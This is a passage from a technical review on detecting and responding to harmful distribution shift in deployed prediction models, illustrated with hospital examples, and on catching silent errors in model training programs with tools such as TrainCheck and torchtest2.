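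The test tracks the average error since the start, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. In the smoking example, the model misses Y by more than 1 for 16% of patients at g = 1 and for 59% at g = −1. If g changes after 900 patients, the true average doesn't exceed the old rate by 5 points until another 117 patients have been seen, and the alarm comes later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, where δ is the false-alarm rate of each test. At δ = 0.05 that is just 20 steps, so a hospital would need a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detection method, whose expected delay is shorter when the loss has risen more.

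### Estimating the error without outcomes

Outcomes can take years to arrive, so many researchers try to estimate a model's error on new inputs before the outcomes are known. One method gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, then computes the model's error on the weighted cases. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that P(Y | inputs) has not changed.

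The smoking example shows what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose g changes from 1 to −1 and the hospital reweights its old records to match the new distribution of X and Z.

| Model | Estimated error at g = −1 | True error |
|---|---|---|
| (X + Z)/2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| X | 2 | 1 |

In the old records, the average of Y given X and Z is (X + Z)/2, whatever weights the hospital uses. The estimate therefore misses the whole rise in error and ranks the two models in the wrong order. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's degradation with certainty without labels, so each label-free method has to rely on an assumption about the shift.

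Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They rely only on the rough order of these predictions, not their exact values. They use old labelled data to choose one threshold for a high true error and another for a high predicted error, so that at most 20% of the cases with a high predicted error have a low true error. They then track the share of new cases above the predicted-error threshold and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen. The false-alarm guarantee holds if cases with a high predicted error but a low true error are no more common in the new data than in the old.

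On four tabular datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but it still flagged between 40% and 90% of the large ones. The share of false discoveries almost always stayed below 25% in the new data, though it sometimes reached 40%. But the shifts suited the method, because Amoukou and colleagues had removed certain groups from the first model's training data and then gradually brought them back, so the second model could learn which groups had large errors. In the smoking example, the size of the old errors is unrelated to X or Z, so the second model would have nothing to learn.

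Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, put the burden of proof on the model. Their filter approves a classifier for a new dataset only if there is good evidence that its accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise, the result is "inconclusive". The filter works in three steps:

1. On separate labelled data from the old environment, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier is right from signals such as its confidence and the gap between its top two classes.
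2. Average the predicted probabilities of being right over the old test data and over the new unlabelled data.
3. Use a statistical test to reject, if possible, the hypothesis that the new average is lower by more than the margin.

They ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with a margin of zero. The filter never approved the classifier in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by at least 3 points. It approved the classifier more than 80% of the time when accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. The average rate of wrong approvals was at most 3.1%, below the intended 5%, on all three collections they tested (satellite images, online comments and images of cells).

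These are good results for natural shifts, but Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and average accuracy. Its guarantee also requires the predicted probabilities to be accurate in the new environment. If they aren't, the developer can correct the margin with a small labelled sample. For example, suppose the filter estimates 90% accuracy on the old data and 89% on the new data, but the true figures are 88% and 80%. It overestimates by 2 points on the old data and by 9 on the new. A margin of 5 points then becomes 5 + 2 − 9 = −2, so the new estimate would have to be 2 points higher than the old one. It is 1 point lower, so the classifier fails, which is correct because its true accuracy fell by 8 points.

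Without labels, even a careful estimate of the error rate can be too rough to check against a small tolerance. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that its best method usually estimated the error rate to within 0.1. That is accurate enough to notice that a detector has stopped working, but not that its error rate has risen by 5 percentage points.

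A hospital with a few outcomes can combine them with many guessed ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model guess the missing outcomes, and use the known ones to correct for its mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

(error rate against guesses, unlabelled cases) + (true error rate − error rate against guesses, labelled cases).

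Suppose the model disagrees with the guesses for 12% of 1,000 unlabelled patients. Among 50 patients with known outcomes, it disagrees with the guesses for 14% and with the truth for 20%. The model's estimated error rate is 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues can use it in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and keep the false-alarm guarantee. Good guesses make the estimate more precise and the alarm earlier, but bad ones can make it less precise than an estimate from the known outcomes alone, so the method uses past data to decide how much to rely on them. In tests on images, language-model answers and a telecommunications task, they report that the method raised the alarm earlier than purely supervised or unsupervised monitoring.

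### Tracing the error to a mechanism

Once the hospital knows that the error has risen, it can use a causal graph to look for the source. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, which in the smoking example is

P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | Y).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, measures the change in the whole distribution. It splits into one term per mechanism. When g changes from 1 to −1, the terms for X, Y and Z are 0, 0 and 4, so the whole change comes from the mechanism that produces Z.

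A large change in the distribution may not affect a given model's error, though. The model that uses X alone has an error of 1 before and after. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) therefore attribute the change in the model's error, rather than the change in the distribution, to individual mechanisms. They start from the old mechanisms, replace them with the new ones one at a time, and record how much the error changes at each step.

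For the predictor (X + Z)/2, replacing P(X) and P(Y | X) leaves the error at 0.5, because neither mechanism has changed. Replacing P(Z | Y) raises the error to 3.5. The change in P(Z | Y) accounts for the whole increase of 3, regardless of the order of the replacements.

When several mechanisms change, the contribution assigned to each can depend on the order in which the changes are considered. Both groups of researchers therefore average each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. This average is its Shapley value, from a method in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The averages always add up to the total change.

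| What changes | Error before and after | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g falls to −1 | 0.5 → 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| g falls to −1 and the variance of X doubles | 0.5 → 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| g falls to 0.5 and the variance of e falls to a third | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the greater variation in smoking adds nothing to the error while g is 1 but adds 1 once g is −1, so its share is the average, 0.5. In the third row, cancer has become easier to predict from smoking, which exactly offsets the error added by the change in g. A test for harmful shift would correctly raise no alarm, but the error would rise to 0.875 if the variance of e returned to its old value.

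Zhang, Singh and colleagues estimate these contributions by reweighting the old records to look as if some of the mechanisms were new. This requires old records that resemble the new ones. In the smoking example, patients with extensive cancer and a large weight gain are so rare in the old data that the weights have infinite variance. The alternative is to fit a model to each mechanism and simulate patients from a combination of old and new mechanisms. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) combines regression with reweighting and shows how to compute confidence intervals.

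Random variation also makes every mechanism look slightly different in two samples. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each variable is independent of the environment given its direct causes. If they find no difference, they fit that mechanism on the combined data and set its contribution to zero. For Z, this means comparing how weight loss depends on the extent of the cancer at each hospital. With 20 known outcomes from the new hospital, the estimate of g would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to easily tell −1 from 1. Without outcomes, the hospital can't make this comparison.

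### When the graph is wrong

Suppose the developer draws the smoking graph backwards, as Z → Y → X. The mechanisms are now P(Z), P(Y | Z) and P(X | Y). When g changes to −1, P(Z) and P(X | Y) stay the same, so the method assigns the whole rise of 3 to the mechanism of Y. The developer would conclude that the disease had changed, when only its effect on weight had changed. The contributions still add up correctly. Both graphs also imply the same independences, so no independence test within either hospital would reveal the mistake. Reversing only the arrow between X and Y would not cause this error, because P(Z | Y) would still be one of the mechanisms.

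A missing variable can also lead the method to attribute a change to the wrong mechanism. In the earlier asbestos example, it would attribute the difference between the hospitals to the mechanism of the disease, when only the unrecorded exposure differs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues assume the graph is correct and the data include every variable in it. They note that an attribution from a wrong graph may still be meaningful but may spread one cause over several mechanisms. A developer can repeat the calculation with each plausible graph and act only on conclusions that most of them share.

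Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many older patients to create a known fault. The new data came from 250 patients at four hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age.

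They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data. This reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on both datasets together. The experiment shows that an attribution can lead to a repair that takes fewer resources and works better than simple retraining. But the age difference was easy to address because the researchers had introduced it themselves and knew where to find suitable data. About 70% of the gap came from other mechanisms, which they left for future work.

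### Looking for the worst subpopulation before use

Attribution has to wait until a model has done badly somewhere. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, look for trouble beforehand, using only a test set from the old environment. The modeller chooses

- the immutable variables F, whose distribution must stay the same,
- the mutable variables M, whose distribution given F may change, and
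- a share s of the patients.

The method then finds the subpopulation of size s with the highest average loss. It may select patients only by their values of M and F, and the distribution of F must match that of the full population.

A sepsis example with invented numbers shows why F matters. Suppose doctors' decisions to order a test can change while the share of patients with sepsis stays fixed.

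| Patients | Share of all patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, tested | 5% | 10% |
| Sepsis, not tested | 5% | 40% |
| No sepsis, tested | 18% | 20% |
| No sepsis, not tested | 72% | 2% |

The overall error rate is 7.5%. The method finds the worst fifth of patients by combining the worst fifth of those with sepsis, none of whom had the test, and the worst fifth of those without sepsis, all of whom did. This group's error rate is 22%. If the method could ignore F, it would choose a group with an error rate of 25%, but a quarter of that group would have sepsis, compared with a tenth of all patients, so the result would mix a change in testing with a change in the disease rate.

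With many variables, the developer has to estimate these quantities. Let μ be the expected loss for a patient with given values of M and F. Let η be the cut-off that a share s of patients with the same F exceed. The average loss in the worst subpopulation is

R = average of [η + max(μ − η, 0)/s].

Putting machine-learning estimates of μ and η straight into this formula can give a badly biased result. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria use a corrected estimator:

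1. Split the test data into several parts.
2. For each part, estimate μ and η from the other parts.
3. Give each patient the value η if the estimated μ is at or below η, and η + (actual loss − η)/s if it is above.
4. Average these values over all patients.

The estimated μ now only decides which patients are in the worst group, and the result is computed from their actual losses. A small error in μ therefore affects only patients near the cut-off, where including or excluding a patient makes little difference to the result.

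Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria prove that the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, as fast as if μ and η were known exactly. The estimate is also approximately Gaussian, so confidence intervals are simple to compute. The main condition is that the errors in μ and η shrink faster than N^(−1/3). For variables such as "test ordered", which take only a few values, the method adds a little random noise to make the cut-off well defined. A very small s requires a lot of data, because the width of the interval grows roughly in proportion to 1/s.

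They tested the method on a sepsis model from Hospital A, using 10,000 held-out emergency patients. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients. At s = 0.39, the worst subpopulation of Hospital A also had a testing rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at Hospital B.

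This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two hospitals in the same network. In theory, the estimate is only a lower bound on performance at Hospital B, so the close match may be partly luck. Accuracy is also a weak test here. Only 2.1% of patients at Hospital A had sepsis, so a model that never predicts it would be right 97.9% of the time.

The worst groups also show when to avoid the model. In the smaller groups, test orders were less correlated with sepsis, which suggests the model will do worse at a hospital that tests widely instead of selectively. A second model, trained by graph surgery to be stable to changes in test ordering, was significantly more accurate in its worst group when s was 0.1 or less.

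The method can change how common a situation is, but it can't create one that never occurs in the data. It can also miss a strong shift if s is too large. Since losses can't be negative, the worst share s of patients can have an average loss of at most the overall average divided by s. In the smoking example, the model's average error on the old data is 0.5, so no subpopulation larger than a seventh of the patients can have an average error of 3.5, which is the model's error at g = −1.

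### Choosing a response

The right response depends on which mechanism has changed and on how many new outcomes the hospital has. In the smoking example, the options at g = −1 have the following average errors:

| Response | Average error |
|---|---|
| Keep (X + Z)/2 | 3.5 |
| Reweight the old records and refit | 3.5 |
| Drop Z | 1 |
| Refit on 6 new patients with known outcomes | 0.83 |
| Refit on 20 new patients with known outcomes | 0.56 |

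Reweighting does nothing here because the relation between Y and the two inputs is the same in every reweighted copy of the old data. It helps when P(Y | inputs) is unchanged and the model fits some kinds of patient badly because the old data had too few of them. The intensive care model partly had this problem, and collecting more old cases of the underrepresented kinds served the same purpose as reweighting.

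Dropping an input is the natural choice when an attribution traces the fault to that input's mechanism and few outcomes are available. The rest of the model must still be sound, so the hospital should check that P(Y | remaining inputs) has not also changed. With enough outcomes, retraining is better because the model can keep Z with the correct sign. Retraining needs only six patients here because there are two inputs. With 20 inputs and the same amount of noise, a refitted linear regression would need more than 41 patients to do better than dropping Z.

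If the mechanism of Y has changed, neither dropping inputs nor reweighting will solve the problem. The hospital needs new outcomes, but it may not have to retrain the model fully. In the scanner example, adding 1 to each prediction would have brought the error back to 0.5, and the ten outcomes that revealed the problem would also give a rough estimate of that correction.

Abstaining is the safest choice when the hospital has no outcomes and the plausible graphs disagree about the cause. Withholding predictions only for patients with unusual inputs may not be enough. At g = −1, the four-standard-deviation check flagged just 3% of patients, so almost all the bad predictions would still reach doctors. In that case, the hospital would have to stop using the model for everyone until it had collected some outcomes.

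Leaving the model alone is sometimes best. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that if nothing has changed, retraining a flexible model on limited new data may only add random error. A developer can instead train a small audit model to predict when the old model is right, which may take less data. For example, if the new labels contain random mistakes at a constant rate, the audit model only has to estimate one number.

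Before any of this, the hospital should rule out a fault in the records themselves, such as a change of units or an inverted image. The remedy for such a fault is to repair the data, because a model retrained on the faulty records would fail as soon as somebody fixed them.

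## Checks on retraining and model updates

Retraining a hospital's model can introduce a new fault. A training program combines the developer's code with a library such as PyTorch, often a compiler, and the hardware's drivers. A mistake in any of these can make the model worse without stopping the program. Developers usually watch the loss, but a falling loss shows only that the model is learning something. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) reports that even for large models, developers still rely on noisy signals sampled only occasionally.

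### A fault that the loss did not show

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025) describes an error during the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model, in a run that took three and a half months on 384 GPUs in 2022. The developers split most of the model's layers across several GPUs. Each GPU also held a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, and these copies should have stayed identical.

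The optimiser, which updates the parameters, had a bug in gradient clipping, a step that limits the size of each update. It clipped the gradients of the copied layers only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates and their parameters diverged.

The program reported no error, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the fault after 10 days, while investigating another problem. The paper and slides from a talk about it give different repair times, from 4 to 12 days. The damage appears when the copies are merged into one model. In a small reproduction, merging changed the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations (parameter updates, each using one batch of data) and by 4.7% after 4,000.

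Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and the training framework each accounted for 32% of them, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%.

### Learning the rules from runs that went well

Their tool, TrainCheck, infers checkable invariants from training runs that developers believe to be correct. It works as follows:

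1. Run some reference programs, such as a library's official examples. Record the calls to the library's functions and the changes to the model and optimiser, along with the iteration and the GPU. Instead of storing the parameters, store a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever any value does.
2. Propose relations by filling in templates. For example, two variables may always be equal, one event may always happen during another, or certain calls may always occur in the same order.
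3. Sort the recorded examples into those that satisfy each relation and those that violate it.
4. Look for a condition that is true of all the satisfying examples and none of the violating ones. If there is one, keep the relation together with its condition. Otherwise, discard the relation.
5. In a new run, record only the relevant calls and variables. Raise an alarm if the condition is true but the relation is not.

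The fourth step is essential for catching the BLOOM error. The relevant relation is that parameters on different GPUs are equal, but this is false for most parameters because most layers are split across GPUs. The reference data had one example that satisfied the relation for every 38 that violated it, so a filter that kept only common relations would have discarded it. TrainCheck instead learned, from a reference run on only two GPUs, that the relation applies to parameters that are not split.

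### How many errors TrainCheck detects

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, six from their earlier collection and 14 new ones. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one iteration of the error taking effect. When they reproduced the BLOOM error, the faulty clipping began in the second iteration and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. Together, methods that look for spikes, stalled trends or anomalies in signals such as the loss and accuracy detected only two of the 20 errors.

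TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the program miscounted the steps and stopped training too early. In the other, it left some weights out of the saved model. TrainCheck doesn't track the variables involved in either error.

People had already noticed and diagnosed all 20 errors, so the detection rate for silent errors in general may differ from 90%. TrainCheck also helped find the causes of six recent problems that nobody had yet explained.

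The detection rate also depends on the reference programs. Two earlier runs of the same program with different settings detected 91% of the 18 detectable errors on average. Two similar programs detected 82%, and five randomly chosen tutorials detected 76%. Tutorials often don't use the specialised feature that contains the bug.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The false-alarm rate was below 2% with five or six reference programs and below 5% with two or three. But six reference programs can produce about 3,000 invariants, so if the rate is the share of invariants that a healthy run violates, 2% would be 60 false alarms. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the list to 100, concentrating on functions that are less well tested or more likely to change. Checking 100 invariants typically slowed training by less than 2%, although very small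 models took up to 1.6 times as long to train.

### Rules written by hand

Developers can also derive rules from how neural networks learn, without any reference runs. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *TFCheck*, provide a library of such rules for TensorFlow, including the following:

- Every parameter that should learn must change during training.
- The initial weights in a layer must differ from one another, or its neurons may all learn the same thing.
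- The average size of an update, divided by the average size of the parameters, should be between 0.0001 and 0.1.
- A neuron should not output zero for every input.

They tested TFCheck on real programs, programs with deliberate changes and synthetic programs, and report that it successfully detected training problems.

Ben Braiek and Khomh's later tool, TheDeepChecker, described in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), works in three phases. Before training, it checks the data, the initial weights and the initial loss. An untrained classifier with ten classes should give each a probability of about 1/10, so its loss should be about ln 10, or 2.3. A much higher loss suggests that the initial weights make its predictions overconfident. The tool then trains the network on a single batch, because a network that can't fit a few examples probably has a fault. Finally,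 it monitors the full training run.

To evaluate TheDeepChecker, Ben Braiek and Khomh injected single faults into working programs and collected 20 real faulty programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. TheDeepChecker covered more kinds of bug than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to training logs, and detected unstable learning more accurately.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents 18 checks that need only a PyTorch model and one batch, and take about a second. One check replaces the first case in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other cases change. They shouldn't, because a patient's prediction should not depend on whose scans are in the same batch. This check found a bug of that kind in GCViT, an image model in a widely used library.

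Gwardys injected 17 kinds of silent bug into healthy models. He developed the tool on 103 models, then froze it and tested it on 191 models from families not used in development. A bug counted as detected only if the altered model failed the tool's checks and the original did not.

| Method | Injected bugs detected | Healthy models with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
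| Original torchtest checks (2019) | 40% | 24% |
| Fitting one batch | 22% | 0% |

Over three random seeds, torchtest2 failed 14 of the 191 supposedly healthy models. Eight of the 14 had real faults, including three that ignored the mask that marks padding in the input. Five were false alarms, and one failed because of the test's reduced settings.

The injected bugs are much easier for torchtest2 to catch than real ones, though. Of 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, only three were silent errors that a test on one batch could catch. The same was true of only three of the 18 publicly available TrainCheck errors. torchtest2 flagged all five of these that Gwardys could test. The other silent errors were mostly in the training loop, the data handling, the framework or the communication between GPUs. A developer can therefore use torchtest2 while writing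 a model, but needs something like TrainCheck for the training run.

### Faults below the training program

A correct program can still produce a wrong model, because the computer often runs a translated version of it. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, rewrites a model's code to make it faster. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 confirmed compiler bugs that caused wrong outputs without warning. One such bug kept an industrial language model, OLMo, from converging during training.

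In a simpler case, a model returned the next number in a stored list each time the program called it. The original code returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler had reused an old translation even though the model's internal counter had changed.

A developer can look for these bugs by giving the original and compiled versions the same inputs and comparing the outputs. But in this case, comparing the first four outputs would not have revealed the bug. Most existing testing tools compile and run each model only once, and five of them together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark. Li and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite existing tests to include patterns that triggered earlier bugs. They found 23 new bugs this way, and PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them.

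TrainCheck detected one compiler bug, which had stopped the model from updating. However, its recording interferes with torch.compile, so it can't analyse the optimised code. If a developer turns off the compiler to run the checks, they will miss any bugs the compiler causes.

Hardware can also cause faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports on defective GPUs that silently corrupt calculations and escape standard error correction. Its diagnostic tool reruns the exact training work that triggered a failure, using the same data. ByteDance has used the tool to deal with 40 such incidents.

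### Keeping an update inside a certified region

Retraining can do harm even if every part of the program works, because a model that learns from new cases may forget what it learned from the old ones. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, limit this by finding a region of parameters in which the old performance is guaranteed. They call it a locally invariant domain. The simplest version is a box:

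1. Choose a limit, such as an error rate of at most 10% on the old environment, and collect labelled cases from it.
2. Give each parameter an interval around its current value. The intervals together form the box.
3. For each old case, work through the network layer by layer to bound the outputs that any parameters in the box could produce. This gives an upper bound on the error anywhere in the box, at no more than four times the cost of an ordinary prediction.
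4. Adjust the intervals to make the box as large as possible while the bound stays within the limit, then check the final box.
5. Retrain with any data and any algorithm. If a parameter leaves its interval, move it back to the nearest end.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent chose the new data, because it depends only on the final parameters. But it covers only performance in the old environment, from which the developer has only a sample. With 1,000 old cases and 95% confidence, the sampling allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires an error bound of at most 6.1% on those cases. This calculation applies only if the developer chose the box without using those cases.

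The smoking example shows the drawback. The old model, (X + Z)/2, gives each input a weight of 0.5. If both weights stay between 0.3 and 0.7, the error at g = 1 can't exceed 0.74. Suppose g has fallen to −1 at the hospital that wants to retrain.

| Model | Weight on X | Weight on Z | Error at g = 1 | Error at g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Retrained without limits | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
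| Retrained, then moved back into the box | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 2.42 |
| Best model in the box for g = −1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 2.14 |
| X alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The box keeps the retrained model from failing on the old patients but also prevents most of the improvement on the new ones. This may be a good compromise if the hospital still sees both kinds of patient and can't tell them apart. If g has changed permanently, the certificate guarantees performance on patients the hospital no longer sees.

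Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on networks that learned ten digits or ten kinds of photograph in five stages, two classes at a time. Its accuracy was generally competitive with methods that reduce forgetting but offer no guarantee. In one of the photograph tests, however, its certified minimum accuracy was below the accuracy those methods achieved. Keeping some old data and using it to compute the box often improved the results on digits considerably.

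The digit network was small, and for the photographs only the last layer of a larger network was updated after the first stage. These limits matter because the bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, which may leave the early layers almost no room to change. The largest box is also not always the most useful. In one test, boxes from early in the search allowed the best learning on the next task, while the later search mostly widened the intervals of weights that had little influence on the output.

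### When the change is legitimate

The certified box can block a correct update. Inferred invariants can also raise false alarms when a developer has good reason to change the method, because they describe what happened in old runs.

In one of TrainCheck's own cases, 48 of the 100 violations it reported were irrelevant. A user's model had stopped learning after they adapted the program to run on several GPUs. They had created the optimiser before preparing the model for this, so the optimiser was updating parameters that the model no longer used. TrainCheck checked the program against invariants from a single reference program for a different kind of network. Of the 52 relevant violations, 33 showed that the program never called the optimiser's update function. Of the irrelevant ones, 26 were reported because the model didn't call a function it didn't need, and seven concerned settings specific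 to the reference program.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues say they could dismiss the irrelevant violations quickly because these fell into a few recognisable groups. Dismissing them is probably easier for the people who built the tool than for a developer who is unsure which differences matter.

Rules about what must be true of the parameters seem to transfer better when the method changes than rules about which functions a program calls. The reference program for the BLOOM error used a different optimiser, in which clipping was not a separate function, so the rules about function calls didn't transfer. The rule that copies of the parameters must be equal still did.

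Hand-written rules can become outdated too. If a developer updates a model with very small steps, the updates may fall below TFCheck's lower limit even though nothing is wrong. The rule about the initial loss doesn't apply when training starts from the old model's weights, because those weights already encode some information about the classes. Gwardys recommends skipping the rule in that case.

Gwardys also suggests paying more attention to a warning that appears after a change than to one that was always there. A developer can run the checks on the old training program first, then make one change at a time. For each new violation, they should ask whether a correct run must obey the violated rule. If not, they can drop the rule or add a verified run of the new method to the reference programs.

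Retraining on new data should cause fewer false alarms than changing the method, because most of these rules concern how the program processes the data, not what the data mean. For the same reason, retraining on wrongly labelled records can satisfy every rule, so the hospital still has to test the new model on patients whose outcomes are reliably known before using it.
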